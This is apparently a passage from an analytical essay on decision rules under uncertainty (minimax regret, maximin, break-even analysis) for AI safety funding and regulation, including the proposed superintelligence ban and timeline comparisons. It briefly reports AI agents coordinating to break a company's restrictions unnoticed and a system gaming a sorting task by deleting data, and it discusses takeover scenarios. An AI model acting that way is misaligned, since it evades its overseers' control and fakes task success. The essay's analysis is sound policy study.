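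This matters most when interested parties propose the options. National Grid has used minimax regret to decide which improvements to the electricity network to start, and Anderson and Zachary warn that firms can game a planner who is choosing among their projects. In one of their examples, a planner picks only project Y when projects X, Y and Z are available, but picks both X and Y when Z is not, even though the projects' costs are independent and the planner never picks Z. A foundation faces the same risk, because applicants usually estimate how well their own work would do. D changes the decision only if its estimate for the slow takeoff is above 87%, so an optimistic estimate could be enough.

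Adding a plainly inferior proposal can't change the foundation's choice under minimax regret. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018) explains that an option that does worse than some other option in every scenario never changes the regret of the other options. People choosing informally can be swayed by such an option. In an experiment the paper recounts, 36% of 106 people chose a good pen over $6 in cash. When the experimenters offered 115 other people the same choice with an ugly pen added, almost nobody took the ugly pen, but 46% took the good one. A grants committee that compares proposals by discussion may therefore be easier to sway than one that uses minimax regret.

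No complete repair keeps the spirit of the rule. Anderson and Zachary show that any rule that combines regrets smoothly and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. As a partial repair, they suggest measuring regret from the median option in each scenario instead of the best. The foundation then chooses B from the original table, and still chooses B when either D or the 41% proposal is added. One extreme proposal has less effect on the median than on the best, though many of them could still move the median.

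Manski rejects the objection. He quotes the statistician Herman Chernoff, who in 1954 felt that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others, and notes that Chernoff gave no further argument. Manski argues that a decision maker wants a good result from the available options and needn't care how the choice would compare with one from a different list. He thinks the only compelling principle for a planner who knows no probabilities is never to choose an option if another does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. A, B and C all satisfy this principle, so he would call all three rational.

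A defender could add that D carries information. If a slow takeoff could go as well as 90%, the foundation has more to lose in that scenario than it thought, and C does slightly better there than B. This reply seems fair when D is a real option with an honest estimate. It fails when somebody submitted D to change the decision. Manski's reply doesn't help much in that case either, because the applicant has manipulated the list of available options.

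### What the axioms require

Decision theorists have tried to settle such disputes by stating principles, or axioms, that a reasonable chooser would follow and then proving which rule satisfies them. Milnor (1951) made an early comparison of several rules this way in *Games Against Nature*.

Leonard Savage, who introduced minimax regret in 1951, published the best-known axioms for expected utility in 1954. In outline, a person must be able to rank all possible actions, and the ranking must be transitive, so someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Savage's sure-thing principle requires that a scenario in which two actions have the same result not affect the choice between them. The value of a result must not depend on the scenario in which it occurs, and judgements about which events are likelier must not depend on the size of the prize. Given some technical conditions,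 anyone who follows these axioms acts as though they assign a probability to every scenario and a value to every result, and choose the action with the highest probability-weighted average value. Maximin breaks the sure-thing principle, as we saw in the scenario with 3% for every option.

Anderson and Zachary note that Savage's original theorem requires infinitely many scenarios, and that many later versions require the planner to have preferences over lotteries between actions, such as tossing a coin to choose between two power stations.

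Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, gave axioms that lead to minimax regret instead. Gulko and Leung list a closely related set from another of his papers. These axioms require a complete and transitive ranking of the options on any one list, but allow the ranking to change when the list does. They treat scenarios symmetrically, so no scenario counts as likelier than another. A planner who is indifferent between two options must not object to a mixture of them, and mixing every option with the same gamble must not change the ranking. The axioms also weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives, so that adding an option must leave the ranking unchanged only if that option is not strictly the best in any scenario. D is strictly the best in the slow takeoff, so Stoye's axioms permit the switch from B to C.

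Each rule gives up something that most people would like to keep:

| Property | Maximin | Minimax regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs no probabilities | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ignores scenarios where every option does equally well | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ignores options that nobody chooses | Yes | No | Yes |

Puppe and Schlag (2006) show in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* that Milnor's axioms single out maximin, the worst-case rule, only if the results that are possible in different scenarios overlap. If every possible result in a bad scenario is worse than every possible result in the good ones, a planner can ignore the bad scenario, apply maximin to the rest, and still satisfy all of the axioms. This is because only the symmetry axiom compares results across scenarios, and it does not apply when no result could occur in both.

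The foundation's table has such a gap, since the entries for a sudden takeover run from 5 to 12 and the others from 40 to 82. If those ranges cover everything that is possible, the axioms are as consistent with ignoring the takeover and choosing C as with choosing A. Ignoring the takeover would be reckless, and Puppe and Schlag don't recommend it, but the axioms rule it out only if a good result in a sudden takeover could at least match a poor result in the milder scenarios. The formal case for maximin is therefore weakest where nobody can do much about the worst case. Puppe and Schlag found a similar gap in the axioms for minimax regret.

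Supporters of maximin have better arguments than the axioms. The rule guarantees a minimum outcome if the scenario set is complete, and nobody can manipulate its choice by adding a losing option. It suits someone who cares little about gains above that minimum, which is one of the conditions the philosopher John Rawls set for using it. A foundation choosing A can't easily claim to meet that condition, because it would have to care little about raising the chance of survival in a gradual failure from 40% to 65%.

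Supporters of minimax regret can point out that it limits how far wrong a planner can go while keeping probabilities out of a public decision. Anderson and Zachary add that a clear procedure protects officials from suspicion of favouritism when their decision costs some firms a lot of money. But the rule still implies something like a belief about probabilities. If the foundation can split its money between B and C, and results change in proportion, putting 70% into B and 30% into C reduces its largest regret to a minimum of 3.5 points. A planner using expected value could choose the same split under any probabilities that make B and C equally good. Minimax regret corresponds to the least favourable of these sets of probabilities, which gives a sudden takeover and a gradual failure a 50% chance each and the slow takeoff none. With those probabilities, no choice has an average regret below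 3.5 points.

Lim and Park (2026) show in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* why this hidden belief causes trouble when planners expect to learn more. A minimax regret plan specifies in advance how to respond to each possible piece of evidence. Those responses make sense for someone who started with the hidden belief and updated it, but the planner never held that belief, so they may look wrong to the planner when the evidence arrives. For example, a drug regulator might publish an approval rule and then reject a drug that meets every condition. Lim and Park propose rules that avoid such reversals, but the planner has to assign probabilities to the evidence that might turn up.

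Supporters of expected value accept probabilities from the start and can argue that the alternatives only hide them. But a made-up probability can look like knowledge. Manski also notes that Savage admitted he couldn't say much about why people should want their choices to be consistent. Still, a foundation can publish the thresholds instead of a single estimate. With the original table, colleagues who put the chance of a sudden takeover at 55% and at 85% would both choose B, so they can argue instead about the entries that might change the decision.

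## Deciding whether a worst-case rule suits a policy

A foundation can publish thresholds because it has a table of numbers. A legislature deciding whether to ban a technology rarely has one, and its members may not agree on even a rough range of probabilities. Maximin looks most attractive in that situation because it requires knowing only the worst outcome of each option. Philosophers and lawyers have argued since the 1970s about when someone may rely on maximin, and a policymaker can use the conditions they proposed as a test.

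### When the rule of thumb applies

John Rawls used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to work out which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. He did not recommend it for most decisions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes him calling it "a rule of thumb" for situations with three features:

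- The chooser can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could have outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three were present to the highest degree.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a precautionary principle for regulators on these conditions. In his example, option A leads to either winning $100 or being shot, option B leads to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist, and nobody knows the probabilities. Maximin selects B, and most people would probably agree, because an extra $50 matters little compared with being shot. But if the chance of being shot turned out to be one in ten million, A might be better. A would also be harder to reject if its prize were a cure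 for the chooser's fatal illness, because the chooser would care a great deal about that gain.

Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. Without that requirement, anyone could block any policy by imagining a catastrophe that might follow from it. Sunstein points out that dismissing an outcome as unrealistic already requires a judgement about its probability. People therefore need a rough probability to apply a rule meant for cases where they have none.

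Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops both fitted his principle. He argued that the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, that the damage could be catastrophic, and that the cost of stabilising emissions is large but manageable. Sunstein disputes the last point, because a country that did everything it could to cut emissions would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty and unemployment. He also says the example of modified crops now looks badly out of date. Gardiner's reasoning was valid in both cases, but it depended on an estimate of what people would lose by being careful, which is easy to get wrong.

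### What precaution costs

In general, Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation because it is likely to reduce people's well-being. He accepts it in four situations:

1. The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
2. They are highly improbable, but so bad that they still dominate the average.
3. Very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, a pattern that statisticians call a fat tail.
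4. Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

In the first two situations, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already justify the precaution without any help from maximin.

In his later paper, Sunstein defends maximin against two objections. Economists often say the rule makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion. He replies that this assumes the chooser has probabilities, which is the point in dispute. Others, including Milton Friedman, say people always act as though they had probabilities. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, yet the dogs can still face real uncertainty.

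His own objections are that removing the worst case can impose grave risks, forgo very large benefits (he calls some of them "miracles"), or create new dangers of unknown probability. He imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and as many other hazards that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90% chance of occurring. It can remove any of them at a high cost. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first catastrophe and have nothing left for the hazards that are very likely to occur. An AI safety funder who plans only for the most dangerous scenario may likewise have nothing left for more likely harms.

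Sunstein would rather ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Maximin would require a ban, which looks like a mistake even without probabilities, because most governments could easily bear the loss. When people can agree on upper and lower bounds, they can also use break-even analysis. A rule that costs $100 million and brings between $150 million and $5 billion in benefits is worth having because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

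He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is a real possibility, its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that some of these measures will prove excessive.

A policymaker can put these arguments to work as five questions about a proposed precaution:

1. Is there evidence that the threat is credible, beyond the fact that someone can imagine it?
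2. Can people agree on a range of probabilities narrow enough to settle the decision? If they can, they should use it and leave maximin alone.
3. Is the worst outcome of acting clearly better than the worst outcome of not acting?
4. What minimum does the precaution guarantee, and how much do people value the gains they would give up above it?
5. What other protection would the same money, staff and political attention have bought?

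### Whether anyone can estimate the danger

The first two questions divide people who write about AI law. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, argued in 2024 that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too weak to justify restrictions. The law professor Matthew Tokson replied in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). According to Tokson, they hold that extinction by AI is so unlike any earlier event that its probability can't be estimated from history, and that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

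Tokson answers that their principle would rule out much existing law, and that governments already act on pandemics and climate change without exact probabilities. He cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. He also thinks the estimates have a basis, because extinction by AI would take several steps and each has some precedent. AI already beats people at chess and Go. Developers once trained a system to sort data quickly, and it learned to delete the data instead because that was quicker. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. Tokson suggests estimating the probability of each step and multiplying them together.

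The multiplication is valid if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but the result can still be imprecise. If informed people's estimates for each of three steps range from 20% to 80%, the product can range from 0.8% to 51%. Real forecasts vary at least as much. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a study of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of extreme AI risks differed by a factor of about 100.

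Each side's evidence helps the other side's conclusion. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can estimate the risk, Rawls's first condition holds and the case for maximin gets stronger. If Tokson is right that experts can estimate it roughly, the condition is at best half met. Tokson calls AI a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin, but a legislator who believed the 10% figure wouldn't need the rule, because a one in ten chance of losing everyone justifies expensive precautions by expected value. Tokson's precedents are more useful for answering Gardiner's demand for a realistic threat, since they are good evidence that the danger is credible, though not of how large it is.

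Narayanan and Kapoor's point about freedom still holds, because it concerns what a state owes the people it restricts, and it has more force the harsher the restriction is. Tokson was defending SB 1047, a California bill that would have set basic safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models. Society gives up little under such requirements, so Rawls's second condition is easy to meet. Tokson doesn't invoke that condition, and he concedes that regulation could be unjustified if policymakers judged that the benefits it impeded outweighed the harms. He makes a good case for modest rules, but justifying a ban would take much more.

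### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could bring 20 years in prison.

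A third part of the bill, quoted in Reason's opinion piece *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. One trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the capacity to deceive people, to modify the system's own functions and to help design weapons of mass destruction.

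The permanent ban and the pause do differently on the test:

| | Permanent ban | Pause until rules exist |
|---|---|---|
| Is the threat credible? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a usable range of probabilities? | Only if the ban would work abroad | Only if the pause would work abroad |
| Worst case of not acting | Extinction or permanent loss of control | The same, before any rules exist |
| Worst case of acting | The same, through another country's AI | The same, or a pause that never ends |
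| Gains given up | Whatever only superintelligence could provide | Some years of progress |

The sponsors can point to real incidents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a statement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that reached the internet on their own, sent one another tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The agents were far from able to disempower humanity, but this was a small-scale example of what the sponsors fear, which is AI slipping out of control before anyone realises.

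The worst case of acting is harder to assess. Opponents say that China would carry on while the United States stopped. If a Chinese laboratory then built a misaligned superintelligence, Americans would be no safer than if their own companies had built it. Acting and not acting would have the same worst outcome, so maximin could not choose between them. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) adds that powerful AI might have prevented some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, and Sanders recalls that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev over nuclear weapons. According to Roll Call, Casar responded to calls to wait for an agreement by saying that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. He has a point about the companies, but it doesn't address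 the concern that China would carry on.

To defend the ban, then, its supporters have to argue that it makes the catastrophe less likely, and so they need probabilities after all. Break-even analysis can show how many. Let p be the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe without the ban, q the share of that chance the ban would remove, and c the cost of the ban, including lost benefits, as a share of what the catastrophe would destroy. The ban is worth having if

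p × q > c

Suppose c is 2%. If the ban would halve the danger, it is worth having whenever p is above 4%, so people whose estimates run from 5% to 50% can all support it. If other countries would mostly carry on and the ban would remove only a tenth of the danger, p has to be above 20%, so the same people will disagree. If the ban would put more careless developers in the lead, q would be negative and no estimate of p could justify it. A legislator may therefore learn more from asking how other governments would respond than from hearing another estimate of p.

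People most dispute Rawls's second condition, on the value of the gains. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher who supports the bill, told the press that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't play such games. His attitude to risk is respectable, but he concedes that the gains could be enormous, and Rawls's chooser cares little about the gains. Someone who expects superintelligence to end most disease might put c at 30%, and then even a perfectly effective ban would need p to be above 30%.

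One good reply from supporters is that most of the benefits don't require superintelligence, and Casar does expect medical breakthroughs from the AI that the bill would still allow. Another is that a ban, unlike extinction, could be reversed, because Congress could repeal it.

The precursor clause weakens the first reply. When they announced the bill, its sponsors said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI, which is one of the traits it prohibits. Reason points out that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw systems that leading laboratories have already developed. The guaranteed minimum would therefore be lower than what people have now. A supporter could answer that the legal limit has to be set well below the point of danger, because a system might pass that point without anyone noticing. That is a fair argument for a safety margin, but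 the losses grow as the margin widens.

A ban could be hard to repeal, since Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes are hard to change once in place. Some people would also suffer permanent losses during the ban. Rawls described a single chooser with a single view of the gains, but the people affected by a policy may value those gains differently. A healthy legislator may care little about better medicine in the 2030s, while a patient with a fatal illness may care about almost nothing else.

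The case for a worst-case rule is stronger for the pause. Sunstein cites the social theorist Jon Elster, who recommended that when the options have the same best outcome, we act as if the worst were bound to happen. A pause delays the best outcome but leaves it available. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, takes roughly this position in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. But the pause would last until a department that doesn't yet exist had finished writing its rules. If it never finished, the pause would become a permanent ban that Congress hadn't decided to impose.

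The fifth question is how much effort the bill would take. Cappelletti reports that it is unlikely to pass a Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. By November, Casar was calling for a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly builds better AI. A narrower bill would give up fewer benefits and might attract Republican votes, but it too would leave open the question about other countries.

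### Limits that can move

Koh and Sanguanmoo use worst-case reasoning to design a rule that is less drastic than a ban. In their model, a company develops a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. The company learns privately during development and can stop at any point but can't undo what it has already developed. It wants to develop the technology at least as far as the regulator would, for instance because other people would bear part of the harm.

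In one of their examples, the benefit rises in proportion to the level of development, the harm rises exponentially, and the company bears only a tenth of the harm. With simple numbers, a company that is 99% sure the technology is beneficial would stop at level 4.6, while a regulator with the same belief would stop at 2.3. The regulator would have to be 99.9% sure before it agreed to 4.6.

The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn, or how fast, or whether it can learn anything useful at all. It therefore chooses the rule that gives the best average result under the least favourable way the company might learn:

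max over rules, min over learning processes, E[regulator's payoff]

The answer is a fixed fee to enter, no further tax on development, and a hard limit. Below the limit, the company can respond freely to what it discovers, and if it becomes worried enough to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. When the possible harms are rare and extreme, each year without a disaster makes the company a little more confident, which can be enough to keep it going when a regulator with the same information would have stopped. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that under a tax that simply rises with development, there is no bound on how bad the result can be for the regulator.

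If the regulator is also learning, the best rule is a limit that rises or falls with the regulator's own beliefs about safety, regardless of the company's assurances.

A limit on development seems a better use of maximin than a ban, because it applies the rule only where probabilities are missing. The regulator assumes the worst about how the company will learn, but starts with an ordinary estimate of whether the technology is harmful. People also give up only the development beyond the limit, and they may get that later. But the model has one company and one regulator, so it doesn't show what a country should do when a rival has no limit.

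It also treats development as a single number, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, but such measures go out of date. Winter and Bullock note that SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the bill's passage and veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. To adjust a limit sensibly, a regulator needs staff who would notice when the measure behind it has gone out of date.

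### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and build the capacity to regulate well later, starting with staff. They want companies to report test results and security measures to the government, independent auditors to check them, and the law to protect employees who disclose serious dangers. They also want better security against the theft of models, and a reserve of outside experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. These measures would cost companies little. They estimate that one reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months.

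Their main reason is that institutions take years to build. If a government waits to hire until the danger is obvious, it will probably act too late or too crudely. Preparation is useful whether the eventual answer is a ban, a moving limit or little or no action, so a government would have little reason to regret it in most futures. The exception is a fast takeoff, in which even a well-informed government might lose its chance to act while waiting for clear evidence.

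Some scholars argue that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss, such as extinction, outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock think the argument is sound in theory but doesn't help much in deciding about AI, since the potential benefits might be just as large as the risks. They prefer to rely on the record of new technologies, which have usually helped people in the long run. That record is weak evidence about extinction, because nobody would be alive to examine it if a technology had already caused extinction.

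They also think governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount" of money, effort and political capital on this preparation. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, the remaining 5% justifies the expense many times over. This is the weakest part of the proposal. The same arithmetic would justify almost any spending on almost any AI danger, so it can't help a government choose between them. Money also doesn't quickly produce more people who can evaluate an advanced model.

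Critics might add that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan because of this concern, and they rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies.

A government that follows their advice still has to decide when to move from preparation to regulation. They suggest "if-then" commitments, rules that take effect only when a stated event occurs. Sanders and Casar thought the events of the summer of 2026 were enough to justify regulation. Officials who disagree should say which events would justify it, and write them into the rule in advance.

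## Estimating where extra effort changes the outcome

A ban or a grant is worthwhile only if it removes enough of the danger. In the table of three options, the case for putting all effort into preparing for a sudden takeover depended mainly on whether the research would raise the chance of a good outcome in that scenario to 12% or to 45%. These figures reflect different amounts of leverage, which is how much one more unit of effort changes the outcome if a given scenario occurs.

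### The logistic argument

Nobody can measure how much extra effort would help prevent a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so AI safety researchers often infer it from how likely success already is. The idea comes from Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a fictional dialogue about a drone company whose head plans to ignore security until he has a working prototype. Amber, an investor, asks a security expert called Coral to give him some tips, since even raising the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10% would be valuable. Coral replies that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. Tactful advice might improve the odds fivefold, from 1,000,000 to 1 against to 200,000 to 1 against, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. She would feel differently about a project that started at 15%.

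The same fivefold improvement is worth very different amounts at different starting points:

| Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 46.9% | 31.9 |
| 50% | 83.3% | 33.3 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.8 |

Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, applied the curve to the whole problem of keeping AI to its intended aims. Suppose that humanity's chance of success, p, is a logistic function of the progress people have made, x, minus the difficulty of the problem, d:

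p = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − d))

This is an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(x − d), so each unit of progress multiplies them by e, or about 2.7. The gain from a little more progress is the slope of the curve:

dp/dx = e^−(x − d) / (1 + e^−(x − d))² = p(1 − p)

The slope is 0.25 when p is 50%, and 0.0099 when p is 1% or 99%. A small amount of progress therefore helps about 25 times as much in an evenly balanced world as in one that is almost certainly lost or safe.

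Which scenarios a planner should focus on depends on how optimistic they are. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 5% expects a world where extra work changes little, so they should focus on worse ones. Shlegeris says that many prominent researchers put the chance of doom well below 50%, and that they often focus on surprisingly bad scenarios for basically this reason. Someone who puts the chance at 95% should focus on better worlds than they expect.

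This argument supports worst-case planning less than it seems to. It implies that optimists should aim at worse scenarios only until the odds are about even, which may be well short of the worst scenario on the list. It also implies that Yudkowsky, who thinks disaster very likely, should aim at better worlds. He arguably does so in his recent turn towards law, since a world whose governments agree to stop is better than the one he expects.

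Pessimists can also take the advice too far, because the scenario's probability still matters. If a researcher's plan depends on five independent lucky events, each with a 50% chance, the scenario it is meant for has about a 3% chance of happening.

### Two scenarios compared

To rank scenarios, a planner multiplies the probability of each scenario, P(s), by the slope of the curve there and by k, the amount of progress that one unit of work produces:

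score = P(s) × p(1 − p) × k

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sudden takeover has a probability of 30% and a 2% chance of success, while a gradual failure has a probability of 70% and a 70% chance of success. If success is worth the same in both scenarios and work is equally productive in both, we can score each by multiplying its probability by the chance of success and the chance of failure. The sudden scenario scores 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.0059, and the gradual one scores 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. An extra unit of work therefore does about 25 times as much good against the gradual failure.

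A supporter of worst-case planning can answer that hardly anyone has worked on the sudden scenario, so the easy discoveries have yet to be made. If progress grows with the logarithm of total effort, for instance, each new person adds ten times as much progress in a field with a tenth as many people. The supporter might add that 2% is too pessimistic and 20% is more accurate.

| Assumptions about the sudden takeover | Chance of success | Productivity (k) | Score |
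|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 1 | 0.0059 |
| Neglected | 2% | 10 | 0.059 |
| More hopeful | 20% | 1 | 0.048 |
| Neglected and more hopeful | 20% | 10 | 0.48 |

With both changes, the sudden scenario scores more than three times as much as the gradual one. Neither change is enough alone, so the supporter has to argue both that the most dangerous scenario is neglected and that it is fairly tractable. The second claim is in tension with their reason for choosing that scenario, which was that it is nearly hopeless.

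The sudden scenario will also stop being neglected if enough people choose it for that reason. At a 20% chance of success, it is the better choice only while work on it is at least three times as productive as work on the gradual scenario. If everyone in the field works on the sudden scenario by default, they will use up that advantage, and they may not notice, because following a default doesn't require anyone to recalculate.

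The slope describes the effect of small improvements, so the ranking can change for a very large funder. With the original numbers, a funder that puts everything into one scenario and improves the odds there tenfold raises the chance of success from 2% to 17% in the sudden takeover, or from 70% to 96% in the gradual failure. Weighted by the probability of each scenario, those gains are 4.5 and 18 percentage points. But the chance of success in the gradual failure can't rise by more than 30 points. The two choices are equal if the funder can improve the odds about 120-fold, and beyond that the sudden takeover is the better target. A government planning a crash programme might therefore be right to work on the sudden takeover even if a small foundation should not.

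### If success has a threshold

Some work, such as a mathematical proof that a system is safe, may be worth nothing until it is finished. If everyone knew how much progress success required, p would be 0 below that threshold and 1 above it, and p(1 − p) would be zero on both sides. Only the unit of work that crossed the threshold would change the outcome. A funder should then ask whether its money, combined with everyone else's, can reach the threshold, and spend it elsewhere if not. Splitting the budget between two such projects could cause both to fail.

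Usually nobody knows where the threshold is, and this uncertainty makes the curve smooth again. The chance of success is the probability that the threshold lies below the progress people will make anyway, and leverage is the probability that it lies just beyond that progress. The logistic curve is one way to describe the uncertainty. A normal distribution (a bell curve) would lead to similar conclusions. At a 1% chance of success, leverage would be about 7% of its peak, compared with 4% on the logistic curve.

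The advice fails when a planner's beliefs are split between worlds where the problem is easy and worlds where it is hopeless. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 50% chance that existing methods are enough to solve the problem and a 50% chance that no one could solve it in time. The overall chance of success is 50%, so the formula gives the highest possible leverage. But the true leverage is close to zero, because more work changes nothing in either case. Before using the formula, a planner should check why p is 50%. If it is an average over easy and hopeless worlds, those worlds belong in separate rows of the scenario set.

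### Planning for the shortest timelines

Many people in AI safety plan for the worst case by working as though timelines are short, meaning that AI will reach a given level of ability soon. They usually argue that few people have prepared for an early arrival and that the risk of takeover is higher if AI arrives soon. The formula supports the first argument, since work is more productive where it has been neglected. It supports the second only up to a point, because extra risk raises leverage when success is likely and lowers it when success is already unlikely.

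In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and William MacAskill compare scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, a leading American company probably does this first, progress then speeds up sharply, and no binding international agreement exists. By 2035, governments and businesses have had a decade to get used to AI like today's, and China has a substantial chance of leading. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and the takeoff is probably slower.

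Their main contribution is to add a term that the logistic argument leaves out. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the people who remain in charge would go on to do something good:

value of work against takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of a future without takeover

They estimate the value of the future as a product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that humanity has avoided takeover and cleared the earlier hurdles. Taylor's figure comes first in each cell and MacAskill's second:

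| Probability of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Those people thinking well and bargaining well with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
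| Product of the four | 0.210 / 0.044 | 0.275 / 0.068 | 0.157 / 0.042 |

Taylor's 76%, for example, comes from separate estimates for China and the United States. On the 2027 timeline, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining an irresistible advantage, and thinks about half of those cases would end with a handful of people in control. Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining such an advantage, and a 22% risk of a coup if it does. Together these make about a 24% chance of extreme concentration of power, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding it.

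The future without takeover therefore looks best on the 2035 timeline. Using rounded products, Taylor and MacAskill calculate that it is worth 1.29 times as much as on the 2027 timeline by Taylor's figures, and 1.54 times by MacAskill's. If a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline, planning for 2027 would have higher leverage only if they could cut it by more than 1.29 points (Taylor) or 1.54 points (MacAskill) on the 2027 timeline.

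Taylor's four factors for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the 0.14 printed in the note. Correcting this error reduces Taylor's estimated advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75% but doesn't change the order of the three dates.

The ratios themselves are fragile because almost all of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the last two factors, about values and reflection. Without those factors, the ratios fall to 1.04 and 1.06. Taylor calls the numbers for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels particularly unsure about the last one. They admit that 2027 might easily have come out ahead if they had made the estimates on another day. A planner who cares only about whether people stay in control can also leave this term out, and the comparison then depends on how much risk the work would remove.

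Their advice about who should plan for which date is more persuasive:

- **Researchers and policymakers who already know the field** should plan for the shorter timelines, where skilled people are scarce and those who can start today may have an unusually large effect.
- **Funders** should plan for something closer to 2035. It would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027, because new organisations take time to build and new researchers take time to train. A slower takeoff might also give funders a period in which they could pay for AI researchers of roughly human ability, in almost any number.
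- **People trying to improve the long-run future**, for example by preventing coups or improving public debate, should tentatively plan for 2045 or so. Their work pays off only if humanity avoids takeover, so its value is proportional to p itself, and Taylor and MacAskill think p is higher when there is more time.

Growth in the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, strengthens the case for funders to wait. Taylor and MacAskill say the community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that continued, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. But spending by governments and other donors would probably have grown too, and the best opportunities might be gone.

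Supporters of short-timeline planning can reply that their work keeps its value if AI arrives late. Taylor and MacAskill partly agree, since research aimed at 2027 builds a community that can later work on other problems. Some long-term projects, such as a programme for secondary-school students or a campaign for state office, would achieve little if AI arrived by 2027. But people can't put off every such project until they know that timelines are long, because a candidate who doesn't run for state office this decade may not be in national office in the next.

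### How likely are short timelines now?

Taylor and MacAskill deliberately left out the probability of each date. A planner has to include it, and forecasts have changed a lot since they wrote in January 2026.

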